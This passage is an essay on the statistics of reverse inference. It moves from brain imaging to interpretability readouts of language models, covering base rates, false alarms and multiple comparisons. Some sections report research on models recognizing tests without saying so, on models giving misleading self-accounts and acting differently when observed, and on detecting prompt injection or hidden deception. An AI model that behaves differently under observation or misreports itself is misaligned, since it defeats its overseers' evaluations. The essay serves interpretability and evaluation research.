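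Yarkoni thought that neither 3.5% nor the website's default of 50% was realistic, because 3.5% reflects what neuroscientists choose to study and 50% is a convenience for comparing terms. A researcher whose task involves only pictures might reasonably start with a 1% probability of pain, and then activity in the dACC, however strong, would not make pain likely.

The prior can also reverse the ranking of explanations. The term "motor" occurred in about 18% of studies, and Yarkoni found it more probable than "pain" throughout the dACC, even though its z-scores were mostly lower. Suppose activity at some location raised the probability of "motor" to 25% (an invented figure) and that of "pain" to 10%. Activity would be 1.4 times as common in motor studies as in studies overall, and 2.9 times as common in pain studies. Machery's ratio would favour pain by about 2 to 1, even though "motor" would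 be two and a half times as probable.

Machery's approach does not support Lieberman and Eisenberger's inference, even though they said that they were not trying to compare the sizes of effects, because z-scores are not likelihoods. A z-score depends on the number of studies as well as on how often those studies report activity, so a higher z-score for one term does not necessarily mean that activity is more likely under it.

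The dispute was also about which alternatives to compare with pain. Lieberman and Eisenberger replied that by "selective" they meant only that pain was a more reliable source of dACC activity than the other terms of interest, and noted that neuroscientists routinely call a region selective after testing a few categories. Yarkoni answered that they had left out fear, reward and the control of automatic bodily functions, all of which were strongly associated with the dACC in Neurosynth. By the same standard, another researcher could leave out pain and call the region selective for fear.

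Lieberman and Eisenberger said they grouped fear and bodily control with pain because the dACC might act as an alarm for many kinds of distress. That would be a reason to claim that the region is selective for distress rather than pain, a claim that needs its own evidence. Yarkoni noted that some researchers think part of the dACC helps prepare movements and has no special connection to emotion. He has the stronger case here. Nobody can test every conceivable process, but Neurosynth ranks more than 3,000 terms, so checking the well-known alternatives would have taken minutes.

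Under Yarkoni's own definition, a region is selective for a function if it is strongly associated with that function and only negligibly with all other readily available alternatives, provided that the researchers have included the main candidates. He admitted that this leaves room for judgment. But it lets critics examine the choice of comparison.

### What a decoder can and cannot explain

Guillermo Del Pinal and Marco Nathan argued in 2017 that decoding avoids the problem that one brain region can have many functions, because it compares patterns of brain activity from phases of the same experiment instead of relying on what other studies found about a region. A researcher trains a classifier on tasks that involve known processes, then applies it to a task whose processes are in dispute. *Data Mining the Brain to Decode the Mind* (Weiskopf, 2021) describes a successful example. Kamitani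 and Tong trained a classifier on scans of people looking at lines tilted one way or the other. They then showed people both sets of lines at once and asked them to attend to one. The classifier identified the attended set with nearly 80% accuracy.

Weiskopf accepts that decoders can be good at prediction, but separates two purposes of reverse inference. Predictive reverse inference uses brain activity as an indicator that a process is occurring. Functional reverse inference also treats that activity as what carries out the process. A blood test used as a biomarker, for example, can reliably reveal a disease without measuring its cause. Similarly, if activity in one brain region carries out a process and also triggers activity in a second region, both regions will predict the process equally well.

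A classifier cannot distinguish these cases, because it is trained only for accuracy. It can exploit finger movements that happen to differ between two tasks, or small traces of information spread over much of the brain. In *What Decoding Can't Do*, Weiskopf mentions a study that decoded the processing of rewards and punishments from 30% of all voxels, in almost every major part of the brain. It is implausible that all of those areas carry out that processing.

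Nor do the weights that a classifier gives to different regions show where the relevant signal is. Suppose region 1 records a signal plus some noise, while region 2 records half of the same noise and none of the signal:

region 1 = signal + noise

region 2 = noise / 2

region 1 − 2 × region 2 = signal

The best classifier gives region 2 twice as much weight as region 1, with the opposite sign, although region 2 contains no information about the signal. Weiskopf cites a similar example from Haufe and colleagues. Critics have replied that such cases arise only when the signal is weak compared with the noise, but Weiskopf notes that researchers often do not know how strong the signal is.

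He adds that tuning a classifier for accuracy can make its weights unstable. In one study, the setting that gave about 72% accuracy produced weight maps with no correlation between repetitions, and raising the correlation to 0.5 reduced accuracy to 50%. Moreover, successfully decoding two tasks does not alone show whether the brain represents different information in each, processes the same information differently, or both.

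Del Pinal and Nathan could accept most of Weiskopf's argument. They want to know which processes a task is likely to engage, not how the brain implements them, and a reliable indicator is enough for that purpose. His argument therefore limits what decoding can explain without ruling out its use as evidence that a process occurred.

The predictive use still faces a difficulty because the classifier learns from task labels, not from the processes themselves. If the training tasks differ in several ways, high accuracy does not show which difference the classifier detected. Testing it on a new task can help, but the results need careful interpretation. Knops and colleagues trained a classifier on leftward and rightward eye movements, then applied it to mental arithmetic. It labelled 61% of additions as "right" and 49% of subtractions as "left", and they inferred that a region near the top of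 the brain contributes to both eye movements and arithmetic. But the classifier must have labelled the other 51% of subtractions as "right", so a "right" label favours addition over subtraction by a factor of only 1.2. Even a much higher factor would not settle whether addition involves a shift of attention to the right or whether arithmetic and eye movements both draw on some more general process.

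### The conditions that survive

A reverse inference is defensible when the researcher names the rival processes, states the reference class and measures how likely the observation is under each rival. The Neurosynth result for painful heat comes close to meeting these conditions. The claim is that a scan comes from someone in pain and not from someone doing the working-memory task or looking at unpleasant photographs. The reference class is the 202 scans from those two tasks. The classifier labelled 65% of the pain scans as pain, and 2% of the 202. Separate rates for the two rivals would be better, because 2% is about four scans, and if all four came from the photograph task, the likelihood ratio for pain against that task would be about 18 instead of 33.

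These measurements let a researcher compare the rival explanations. To conclude that pain probably occurred, the researcher also needs a prior and some reason to think no important alternative is missing.

The likelihoods can be hard to obtain, as Lieberman and Eisenberger's earlier work on social exclusion illustrates. In 2003 they inferred from dACC activity that social pain shares mechanisms with physical pain. One rival explanation is that the activity reflects surprise at being excluded. To compare the two explanations, researchers would need to know how often the activity occurs in people who are hurt but not surprised, and in people who are surprised but not hurt. They cannot easily produce either state on its own. Researchers studying a language model can run the same system on thousands of chosen prompts and alter its activations directly, so they have less reason to leave these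 rates unmeasured.

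## From a decoded word to a type of reasoning

Poldrack's three-step argument about brain activity carries over to lenses with little change:

1. Signature S appeared while the model did this task.
2. In earlier cases, S appeared when models reasoned in way R.
3. Therefore, the model reasoned in way R on this task.

In the spider example, S is "spider" ranking high in the middle layers before "eight" outranks it, and R is two-step reasoning. As before, the argument is invalid because S might also appear when a model reasons in some other way.

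With lenses, it is also easy to skip step 2. Nothing about the striatum suggests reward, so brain researchers have to cite earlier studies that connect the two. A lens produces ordinary words, so a reader who sees "spider" can imagine how a person would solve the problem without asking whether anyone has established how models solve it. Loose wording makes the step easier to skip. In a figure caption, Barez and colleagues describe the logit lens as showing which tokens a model is "considering", although they warn in their survey that the model may never use a decoded token.

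*Recovering Lesion Parameters from Aphasic Picture Naming Error Profiles* (2026) objects that such methods identify what correlates with a model's behaviour, not what would produce it. The paper proposes a stricter test. Researchers damage a model, infer the damage from its mistakes in naming pictures, and apply the inferred damage to a fresh copy. If the inference is right, the copy should make the same mistakes. The objection is fair to lenses, but the paper also applies it to activation patching, which does intervene on the model.

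### Five claims

Going from a readout to a type of reasoning involves five claims, each stronger than the last. For the spider prompt, they are:

1. The word can be decoded. A lens ranks "spider" near the top at some middle layer.
2. The information is present. By that layer, the model has worked out that the animal is a spider.
3. Later layers use the information. The answer depends on it.
4. The information is a step in a certain algorithm. The model identifies the animal, then looks up the number of legs for whichever animal it identified.
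5. The algorithm counts as a named type of reasoning, in this case "multi-step".

A content claim goes only as far as the second item, while a process claim goes at least as far as the fourth. Each claim in the list can be true even if the next, stronger one is false.

A word can be decodable before the model has computed it. In the toy model with three words, the activation after layer 1 had a score of 0 for "eight", but the tuned lens gave "eight" a probability of 0.68 because it had learned what layer 2 would add.

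Information can also be present without contributing to the answer. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda considers the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". At "Jordan", the model hasn't yet processed the words that determine which fact is relevant, so it retrieves many, including "Chicago" as well as "basketball". "Chicago" is present in the activation, but the model can answer "basketball" without it.

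Sometimes a decoded word suggests the opposite of what the model does next. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food, then made it begin a new answer by picking the option it had rejected. "BUT" appeared strongly in the readout right after this. But in 88% of cases, the model went on to argue for the option it had been made to pick. The decoded objection may have affected the wording, but it did not produce the reversal that "BUT" suggests.

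Nor does use of the information establish the algorithm. Consider the prompt "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is". Nanda describes a possible model that never looks up the capital of France. It works out in parallel that the answer is something French and that it is a capital, and adds the two together. To see why this matters, suppose that "French", "German", "capital" and "country" are perpendicular vectors of length one, and that each word's direction is a sum of two of them:

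Paris = French + capital

Berlin = German + capital

France = French + country

Germany = German + country

The activation might be French + country at an early layer, where "France" scores highest, and French + capital at a later one, where "Paris" does. This is the signature of two-step reasoning. Now suppose a researcher edits the later activation, replacing "France" with "Germany":

French + capital − France + Germany = German + capital = Berlin

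The edit changes the answer only because "France" and "Paris" share a component. The model has no lookup from country to capital, but the answer changes just as it would if the model had looked up the new country's capital.

Comparing edits to the country with edits to the answer can also expose this. In the parallel model, replacing "Paris" with "Berlin" changes the activation in the same way as replacing "France" with "Germany". If a model looks up the capital, editing the country before the lookup should work better than editing the answer at that point. Gurnee and colleagues found that pattern in Claude, so Nanda thinks the parallel account is unlikely there. In Qwen 3.6 27B, though, the two edits were about equally effective on some of the prompts Nanda examined.

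Finally, people can agree on what a model computes and still disagree about what to call it. When Claude writes a rhyming couplet, it represents possible final words well before the end of the line. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) discusses Williams's analysis of whether such representations are intentions. Williams accepts that they can concern words at least ten tokens ahead and help produce those words. He doubts that they involve the commitment typical of human intentions, because a rhyme the model did not choose still influences the line. Friedman and Duede reply that people also keep a plan B in mind and shape plan A to leave it open. Both sides accept the experimental results but disagree about what an intention is.

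### Defining types of reasoning without a lens

Calling a readout "multi-step reasoning" is informative only if the term has a definition that someone could apply without a lens. If it simply means that an intermediate word ranks first before the answer does, every such readout counts as multi-step reasoning, so the false-alarm rate is zero by definition and the label adds nothing to the readout. Two of the common labels could be defined as follows.

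An answer is recalled if the model gives it to a question from its training data but fails on new questions that follow the same rule. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, describe small transformers trained on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock (with seven hours, 5 + 4 = 2). Early in training, the transformers' answers fit this definition because they had memorized the sums in the training data and did badly on all others. The definition is harder to apply to a large language model because its training data may run to trillions of tokens, and researchers often can't tell which questions are new to it.

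An answer is multi-step if it passes two tests. First, replacing the model's internal state for the intermediate result changes the answer to match; for example, putting the state for "ant" into the spider prompt produces "6". Second, at some layer this replacement works better than replacing the state for the answer itself, which rules out the parallel model. Researchers can find these states without a lens by comparing activations on prompts about different animals. Gurnee and colleagues used a similar method to check their results on multi-step arithmetic and found the intermediate results in the same bands of layers as with the Jacobian lens.

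The modular addition networks also provide a borderline case. Partway through training, they had developed a general algorithm that turns each number into a rotation around a circle, combines the two rotations and reads off the sum, but they still had the memorized answers and did badly on new sums. If such a network correctly answers a sum from its training data, the answer counts as recalled under the definition, even though the rotation algorithm may have contributed to it. Measuring how much each mechanism contributed would be more accurate than choosing one label.

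"Planned" and "intuitive" need definitions too. Williams's criteria for intention, such as representing a distant outcome and sticking to it, are a reasonable start for "planned". "Intuitive" is harder to define, because psychologists often identify intuition by its speed, and a standard transformer puts every token through the same number of layers.

### Concepts, propositions and attitudes

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, also points out that knowing which concepts are active doesn't show which proposition a model is representing. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even the complete proposition doesn't show the model's attitude towards it. The model might treat the proposition as true, aim to make it true, or suppose it for the sake of argument.

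The claim that a model had a wrong first intuition and then corrected it implies that the model accepted the wrong answer, at least briefly. But a wrong answer at the top of an early readout might be one candidate among several, or just a word that often occurs near the words in the prompt.

Chalmers proposes "thought logging", a system that records a model's attitudes over time, as a long-term goal. A chess program's log might record the goal of winning and an 80% probability of winning with a certain queen move. Fuller versions would also record the reasons for each attitude and the mechanisms that produced it. By this standard, a lens produces a partial log of concepts, whereas a process claim is about reasons or mechanisms.

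Chalmers thinks some progress is already possible. In one study he describes, Feng and colleagues trained probes (classifiers that read a model's activations) to find names and countries in a text, and another probe to determine which name went with which country. Together, the probes could recover propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy". But the researchers had to specify the categories in advance, and Chalmers thinks the method is far from being able to log arbitrary thoughts.

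### Models compared with brains

Models are easier to study than brains in several ways. An fMRI scan detects neural activity only indirectly, whereas a researcher with a model's weights can read every activation, repeat a run exactly, and change one component while leaving the rest alone. Millière and Buckner point out that neuroscientists cannot currently control a brain this closely.

They think researchers should use that control, because decoding alone proves little. If someone throws block letters into a pond, a sufficiently powerful device might recover the word from the ripples, but the pond doesn't represent the word. Millière and Buckner adopt three conditions for an activation pattern to represent something. It must carry information about that thing, influence the model's behaviour in a way relevant to the task, and be capable of misrepresenting the thing. Ordinary probes address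 only the first condition, and a readout from a single prompt addresses no more than that.

Interventions also have limits. They usually require full access to the weights, which outsiders don't have for models such as Claude. An edit can also push a model into an unnatural state, so a change in its output may result from general disruption rather than the hypothesized mechanism.

Lenses decode only single tokens, a restriction with no close parallel in brain scanning. Nanda expects models to have an internal direction for twenty-two even if their vocabulary splits numbers into digits. If an intermediate result has no token of its own, a model could reason in two steps without producing the expected signature. The hit rate therefore depends partly on the vocabulary.

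Brains also resemble one another more than models do. Broca's area is in roughly the same place in most people, whereas two models can differ in vocabulary, training and number of layers. Even the usefulness of a lens can vary between models. Gurnee and colleagues reported that the Jacobian lens improved on the logit lens in Claude, but *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* found that it did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium.

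Training can also make a signature more or less common within a single model. Gurnee and colleagues told a Claude model to copy a sentence without thinking about a named thing, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The forbidden concept appeared in the readouts on nearly every trial, in both the finished model and the base model it was trained from. Words beginning with "fail" reached the top five on 93% of the finished model's trials but only 17% of the base model's. If those words are a signature of noticing a failure, their rate in one version is a poor guide to their rate in the other. Gurnee and colleagues add that the instruction itself, rather than the failure to follow it, may have caused the words to appear.

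### Evidence from behaviour

Friedman and Duede argue that methods for looking inside models are "too fragile" to identify mental states unless researchers ground them in behaviour. They criticize the common procedure of listing the typical features of a belief and then searching for an internal state that has them. These features include being accurate, fitting with other beliefs, applying across topics and guiding behaviour.

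States other than belief can have much the same features. Philosophers distinguish believing something from accepting it for practical purposes, as a lawyer might accept a client's innocence during a trial. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay fairly constant across situations, while acceptance varies with what is at stake. To tell them apart, a researcher has to vary the evidence and the stakes and observe what the system does. A probe trained to separate true sentences from false ones does not distinguish belief from acceptance.

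Friedman and Duede draw a parallel with research on weakly electric fish, which sense objects through distortions in an electric field. Neuroscientists had studied the fish's responses using signals that covered the whole body. When researchers observed the fish hunting, they found that prey produce much more localized signals. This behavioural finding led them to experiment with localized signals, which revealed an internal filtering mechanism that the earlier work would have missed.

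For language models, they recommend tests that vary the prompt, the earlier conversation and the tools available. The tests should also be severe, meaning that a model without the capability being tested would almost certainly fail them. In Bayesian terms, a severe test has a false-alarm rate close to zero.

Friedman and Duede's argument is strongest for deciding whether an algorithm deserves a name such as "belief" or "planning", since those concepts are partly about how a system behaves across situations. It is weaker for identifying which algorithm ran, because a model that looks up the number of legs and a model that has memorized the answer can respond identically to the spider prompt. Varying the prompt may distinguish the two, but an intervention tests the difference directly. Friedman and Duede also acknowledge that models can give misleading accounts of themselves and may act differently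 when they detect that they are being observed, which are both problems for behavioural tests.

The disagreement with Millière and Buckner is therefore smaller than it looks. Friedman and Duede accept that internal methods can produce important results, but deny that these provide most of the explanation. For claims about types of reasoning, behaviour helps define the type and suggests rival explanations, and interventions can then show which explanation fits a particular run.

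### Mapping functions onto parts of a model

Two projects from 2026 looked for parts of language models that specialize in particular functions. Neither relied on lens readouts, but both tested the relationship from function to part and from part to function.

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, studied 46 tasks involving language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning or social reasoning. They used six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. Each task consisted of pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They scored each neuron by multiplying two quantities:

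score = (activation on original − activation on altered version) × gradient

The gradient measures how much a small change in the neuron's activation affects the model's preference for the original answer over the altered one. A neuron therefore scores highly if its activation changes from one problem to the other and the model's answer is sensitive to that change.

Han and colleagues went from function to part by comparing the top 0.1% of neurons for each task. These neurons overlapped by an average of 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. The researchers went from part to function by replacing the activations of one task's top neurons with the values those neurons had on the altered problems, then measuring how much accuracy fell on other tasks.

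| Domain of the altered neurons | Accuracy drop, same domain | Accuracy drop, other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

These results are strong evidence about which tasks depend on which neurons. A reverse inference, however, requires the probability that a model is reasoning about people's minds, given that its "social" neurons are active on a new task. The accuracy drops don't provide that probability, because neurons can be active without affecting the answer.

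The labels are also provisional. Han and colleagues assigned tasks to domains according to the brain networks they expected each task to engage, and they note that many of the tasks have not been tested directly in brain studies. The map also does not fit GPT-2, which performed no better than chance on the reasoning tasks. GPT-2 separated language from everything else but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning. Han and colleagues take this as evidence that the finer divisions reflect reasoning and not just differences in vocabulary between the tasks.

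In *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) grouped the model's internal features, instead of individual neurons, into 270 "parcels" that responded to similar tasks. They worked mainly with the small model Gemma2-2B and linked the parcels to capabilities such as language understanding. For a given capability, the most strongly linked parcels were more active than unrelated ones, and a given parcel was more active for its most strongly linked capabilities than for unrelated ones. In both comparisons, suppressing linked units also reduced the probability of the correct answer more than suppressing unrelated units did.

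The comparison with unrelated units is an easy test, because the serious rivals to a proposed function are the next most plausible functions, as in the dispute over pain and the anterior cingulate. Sun and colleagues report the activation differences mainly as t-statistics, which, like the z-scores in that dispute, do not directly measure effect size. For the comparison between parcels, the t-statistics imply average differences of only about 0.4 to 0.6 standard deviations. Activation and intervention effects were also used to help determine the links, so the tests are independent evidence only if they used different data from those used to determine the links.

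Both projects classify tasks mainly by subject or capability, whereas claims based on lenses are usually about how a model solved a task. Han and colleagues count arithmetic as formal reasoning whether the model calculates the sum or remembers it. To distinguish calculation from memory with a readout, researchers would need examples of each, identified without the lens, and a count of how often the signature appears in each.

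## Base rates, false alarms and the number of places searched

Suppose researchers have counted how often a signature appears with and without a certain process. In this invented example, the process occurs in 1% of a model's runs. Its signature appears in 80% of those runs and in 5% of the others. Out of 1,000 runs, 10 involve the process and 8 of those show the signature, but so do about 50 of the other 990. A run with the signature therefore has about a 14% chance of involving the process:

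0.80 × 0.01 / (0.80 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) = 0.14

The signature's Bayes factor is 16, which counts as strong evidence on Jeffreys's scale and is about seven times the factor for Broca's area. The posterior is still low because runs without the process outnumber runs with it by 99 to 1.

The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the other two as they were.

| Input | Original value | New value | Posterior |
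|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 80% | 40% | 7% |
| Hit rate | 80% | 100% | 17% |
| False-alarm rate | 5% | 20% | 4% |
| False-alarm rate | 5% | 1% | 45% |
| False-alarm rate | 5% | 0.1% | 89% |
| Prior | 1% | 0.1% | 2% |
| Prior | 1% | 10% | 64% |
| Prior | 1% | 50% | 94% |

Even a perfect hit rate barely raises the probability that the process occurred, whereas a much lower false-alarm rate makes the process likely. The false-alarm rate is usually unknown. Researchers tend to develop a signature on prompts where they expect the process to occur, so they have some idea of the hit rate. To measure the false-alarm rate, they also need similar runs without the process. If the prior is unknown too, as it often is, researchers can report the posterior for several priors and let readers choose. But without a false-alarm rate, they can't calculate even the Bayes factor.

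### Recognizing a test

How often a model takes a prompt to be a test can vary so much between datasets that a prior suited to one would be badly wrong for another. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained the open model Qwen3.5-27B to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it took a prompt to be a test, and to stop mentioning tests in its reasoning. The symbol gives each run a label that does not depend on a lens. It appeared in 99.9% of answers to TruthfulQA, a set of quiz questions, but in only 14.8% of answers to WildChat, a collection of real user conversations.

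Donnelly and colleagues then checked whether Jacobian lens readouts could predict the symbol before the model produced it. They scored each run by the probability the lens gave to words about evaluation. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a random run with the symbol scores higher than a random run without it, so guessing gives 0.5. A word list from Anthropic reached a median of 0.531 across four datasets. A longer list reached 0.717, ranging from 0.821 on WildChat to 0.516 on Triggers.

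Even 0.717 is probably an overestimate, because it is the best result across 22 ways of scoring the readouts and 11 points in the run. On one of the four datasets, the first word of the prompt was enough to predict the symbol with an AUC of 0.973, so a readout could do well there without detecting any awareness of a test.

A score with a good AUC can also give a very low posterior when the state it detects is rare. In a study of Claude Opus 4.6, Gurnee and colleagues compared lens scores with a natural-language autoencoder, a separate method that turns activations into sentences. The autoencoder flagged 198 of about 94,000 positions, or 0.2%, as showing unspoken awareness of a test. The lens score, based on the words "fictional" and "simulation", separated flagged from unflagged positions with an AUC of 0.853. But this comparison used all 198 flagged positions and only 594 of the others,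 so flagged positions made up 25% of the sample, compared with 0.2% of the full set.

If the lens scores of flagged and unflagged positions follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that 20% of unflagged positions exceed would catch 74% of flagged ones. Of the positions above that threshold, 55% would be flagged in the sample but fewer than 1% in the full set of 94,000, only because the base rate is lower in the full set.

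### Searching a thousand cells

So far, the signature has been a single observation that either occurs or does not. In practice, a researcher often searches for a word anywhere in a table with one cell for each combination of layer and token position. Gurnee and colleagues report readouts from 25 layers, so a 40-token passage gives 1,000 cells.

Suppose a word has a 0.1% chance of ranking high in any one cell when the model is not using the concept (another invented figure). If the cells are independent, the chance of at least one hit is one minus the chance of a miss in every cell:

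1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.63

A word that is rare in each cell therefore turns up somewhere in most tables. If a process has a prior probability of 1% and the researcher names one cell in advance, where the hit rate is 80%, a hit raises the probability of the process to 89%. If the researcher instead searches all 1,000 cells, a hit raises it to only 1.6%, even if the search never misses a real case.

Statisticians call this the multiple comparisons problem. In a well-known 2009 demonstration, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. An analysis that did not correct for the number of brain locations tested found several that seemed to respond. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar exercise with BERT, a language model, using random weights instead of trained ones. The researchers looked for a relationship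 between the model's activations on 300 sentences from film reviews and whether each sentence was positive or negative. Some combinations of layer and activation pattern passed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, although the model had learned nothing.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable error rate by the number of comparisons. For an overall false-alarm rate of at most 5% across 1,000 cells, each cell's rate can be at most 0.005%. This works however the cells are related. But if many cells nearly duplicate their neighbours, the correction is stricter than it needs to be, and researchers will miss real signals.

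### Neighbouring layers

Cells from adjacent layers of a lens table resemble each other because each layer only adds to the residual stream. If all 25 layers gave the same readout at each position, the 1,000 cells would amount to 40 independent ones, and the chance of a false hit would fall from 63% to 4%. For real tables, the chance is usually between these two figures.

The same correlation makes false hits come in runs. When Gurnee and colleagues gave an AI agent access to lens readouts, they told it that an idea is more credible if it appears across several layers or nearby positions. This advice is reasonable, but an idea may appear in several layers only because they share the same noise.

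Rahimimovassagh, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *One Mistake, Three Layers*, measured how often this happens in a 48-layer model that predicts protein structures. They trained a probe at each layer to find the parts of a protein where other molecules bind. They then shuffled the labels to see what chance alone would produce, and set each layer's threshold so that about 5% of shuffled results would exceed it. The middle column below shows the results expected if the layers were independent, and the last column shows the measured results.

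| Rule for declaring a signal | False alarms if layers were independent | Measured false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Any one layer exceeds the threshold | 91% | 68–71% |
| Three layers in a row exceed it | 0.5% | 12–17% |
| Five layers in a row exceed it | 0.001% | 4–7% |

Correlation between layers makes a false alarm at some layer less likely, but it makes false alarms at three layers in a row more than 20 times as likely. The percentages come from trained probes on a protein model, so they will not carry over to lenses on language models. Layers in language models should still be correlated for the same reason, since each layer in both kinds of model builds on the output of the one before.

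Correlation can also distort claims about when a signal first appears. Rahimimovassagh and colleagues simulated a weak signal that began at stage 20 of 65. When the stages were strongly correlated, the signal appeared to begin at stage 1 under the rule requiring three in a row, but at the correct stage, 20, under the rule requiring five. A claim that a model identifies the spider at a particular layer could be wrong for the same reason.

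### Related words and words chosen afterwards

The instructions for the AI agent also recommended searching for a family of related words instead of one exact term. A single term could miss a concept that the model expresses differently, but each additional word adds another chance of a false hit.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) looked for signs that the open model Qwen3-8B regarded a statement as false by counting how many of 15 English and 35 Chinese words appeared in the top ten. The list included "false" and "incorrect", but also "confusing". If each of the 50 words independently had a 0.1% chance of appearing in the top ten, the chance of finding at least one in a given cell would be about 5%. The real figure would probably be lower, because words with similar meanings tend to rank high together.

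The researchers reduced the problem by averaging the count over the whole response instead of looking for a single hit. But they took the Chinese words from the model's own reasoning, so the list is tailored to that text and needs to be tested on other text.

The search is widest when someone chooses the word after seeing the table. Every cell has a top-ranked word, whatever the model is doing, so a large table is likely to contain something suggestive. Suppose a reader would have found any of 200 words revealing, and each has an independent 0.1% chance of ranking high in a cell. A single cell then has an 18% chance of containing at least one of them. The reader reports one word, but a fair calculation must include the other 199, and nobody can list them reliably afterwards. The solution is to use one set of prompts to choose the words, layers, positions and scoring rule, then apply those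 choices unchanged to a new set.

### Permutation tests

Researchers do not have to guess how many independent comparisons a table contains. A permutation test measures how often the whole search produces an impressive result by chance. Suppose they have 100 prompts on which the process occurs and 100 on which it does not, all identified without the lens and written so that their token positions correspond. The test has three steps:

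1. In each cell, compare how often the word ranks high in the two groups, and record the largest difference anywhere in the table.
2. Shuffle the labels among the 200 prompts, repeat the search, and again record the largest difference.
3. Repeat the second step 1,000 times, and count how often the shuffled data match or exceed the original result.

If 30 of the 1,000 shuffles produce a difference at least as large as the original one, a search of this kind would find such a difference about 3% of the time even if the readouts had nothing to do with the process. The shuffling keeps each prompt's table intact, which preserves the correlations between layers, positions and words. The search after each shuffle must repeat every choice made in the original search, so if the researchers picked the best of 50 words, they must pick the best of 50 again each time.

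The shuffling also has to preserve any other structure in the data. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) compares attention heads, the separate units that make up a layer's attention. Heads in the same layer receive the same input, so treating them as independent evidence would exaggerate the result. The paper therefore shuffles labels only within each layer. Prompts that are slight variations of one another create a similar problem, because 20 versions of one question provide much less evidence than 20 different questions.

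A permutation test does not give the probability that the process occurred in a particular run. Calculating that probability requires the false-alarm rate of the whole search in a single run. If each prompt has its own expected word, researchers can roughly estimate this rate by searching each prompt's table for another prompt's word, such as the spider prompt's table for "France". If 30 of 200 mismatched searches produce a hit, the estimated false-alarm rate is 15%. This estimate accounts for the size of the table, but some words appear in readouts more often than others regardless of the prompt.

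Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to copy a sentence while concentrating on both citrus fruits and farm animals. At tokens where words for one concept appeared in the top ten, words for the other also appeared 46% of the time. As a mismatched comparison, they looked for the second concept in a different prompt, and the figure was 53%. The overlap was therefore no greater than chance, so it does not suggest that the model was deliberately combining the two.

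### Holding a concept in mind

A simpler version of the copying task shows how much the interpretation of a readout depends on the reference class. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through "crookedly", the word "orange" ranked first at several layers. A reader might infer that the model was deliberately representing the fruit, as instructed.

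The researchers tested this more widely with several Claude models and many concepts, and added a version in which the models had to work out a sum while copying. A trial counted as a hit if the expected word or number ranked first at any layer and position. The hit rate was about zero when the models had no instruction about the target. When they were told to concentrate on it, the target appeared on a substantial fraction of trials, and larger models tended to do better. Compared with the no-instruction baseline, the signature looks almost perfectly selective.

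Other comparisons give a very different result. Hits were less common when the prompt described the target as irrelevant to the task than when it told the model to concentrate on the target, but they still occurred. When the prompt merely mentioned the target, hits occurred on most trials, and telling the model to concentrate on it raised the rate only modestly. Telling the model not to think about the target produced about the same rate as merely mentioning it.

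The following rates are invented, but their order matches these findings. Suppose that an instruction to concentrate produces a hit on 85% of trials.

| Comparison | Hit rate in comparison | Bayes factor for "concentrate" | Posterior from a prior of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction or mention | 0.5% | 170 | 99% |
| "Irrelevant to this task" | 30% | 2.8 | 74% |
| Bare mention, or "do not think about" | 75% | 1.1 | 53% |

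On these figures, "orange" is strong evidence that the prompt mentioned the fruit, but almost no evidence that the model was following an instruction to concentrate on it. With a mixed reference class, in which 10% of the comparison prompts mention the fruit, the false-alarm rate is about 8% and the Bayes factor about 11. Someone could therefore make the signature look weaker or stronger just by including more or fewer prompts that mention the target.

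When a prompt only mentions oranges and the lens registers a hit, the activation may really contain information about oranges. In that case the content claim is true, and the hit is a false alarm only for the process claim that the model was deliberately concentrating on them.

The hit rate can also depend on how the instruction is worded. In a third task, the models silently counted the characters in each line of a passage. In Claude Opus 4.5, the share of top-ranked numbers that matched the true count ranged from 14% to 56% across wordings.

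*Internal State Control Is a General Property of LLMs* describes similar tests on open models with as few as 270 million parameters. Telling a model to think about a concept raised the concept's presence above the baseline in every model, while telling it not to left the concept near the baseline, though often slightly above. These results may differ from Claude's because the models differ or because the measures do. These tests measured how closely activations at each layer aligned with the concept, whereas a rule that counts a first-place rank anywhere as a hit can be satisfied by a brief appearance.

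The Claude experiment does support the narrower conclusion that the wording of the instruction affected the readouts. Both kinds of prompt named the target, but calling it irrelevant produced fewer hits than merely mentioning it in every model. This is a forward inference from a change in the prompt to a change in the readouts. It does not let a reader infer from "orange" in a single run which instruction produced it.

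### Generating and confirming hypotheses

In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda calls the Jacobian lens clearly useful for generating hypotheses but less useful for validating them. Nanda was impressed when the lens suggested that a model reading search results had recognized a prompt injection (text planted to make an AI follow someone else's instructions), an explanation Nanda would not have thought of unaided. But Nanda suspects that a search for hidden deception would produce many false positives, and asks for more data on how often they occur. Donnelly and colleagues' experiment comes closest to providing this data, but it covers one kind of internal state in one specially trained model and reports an AUC rather than a false-alarm rate.

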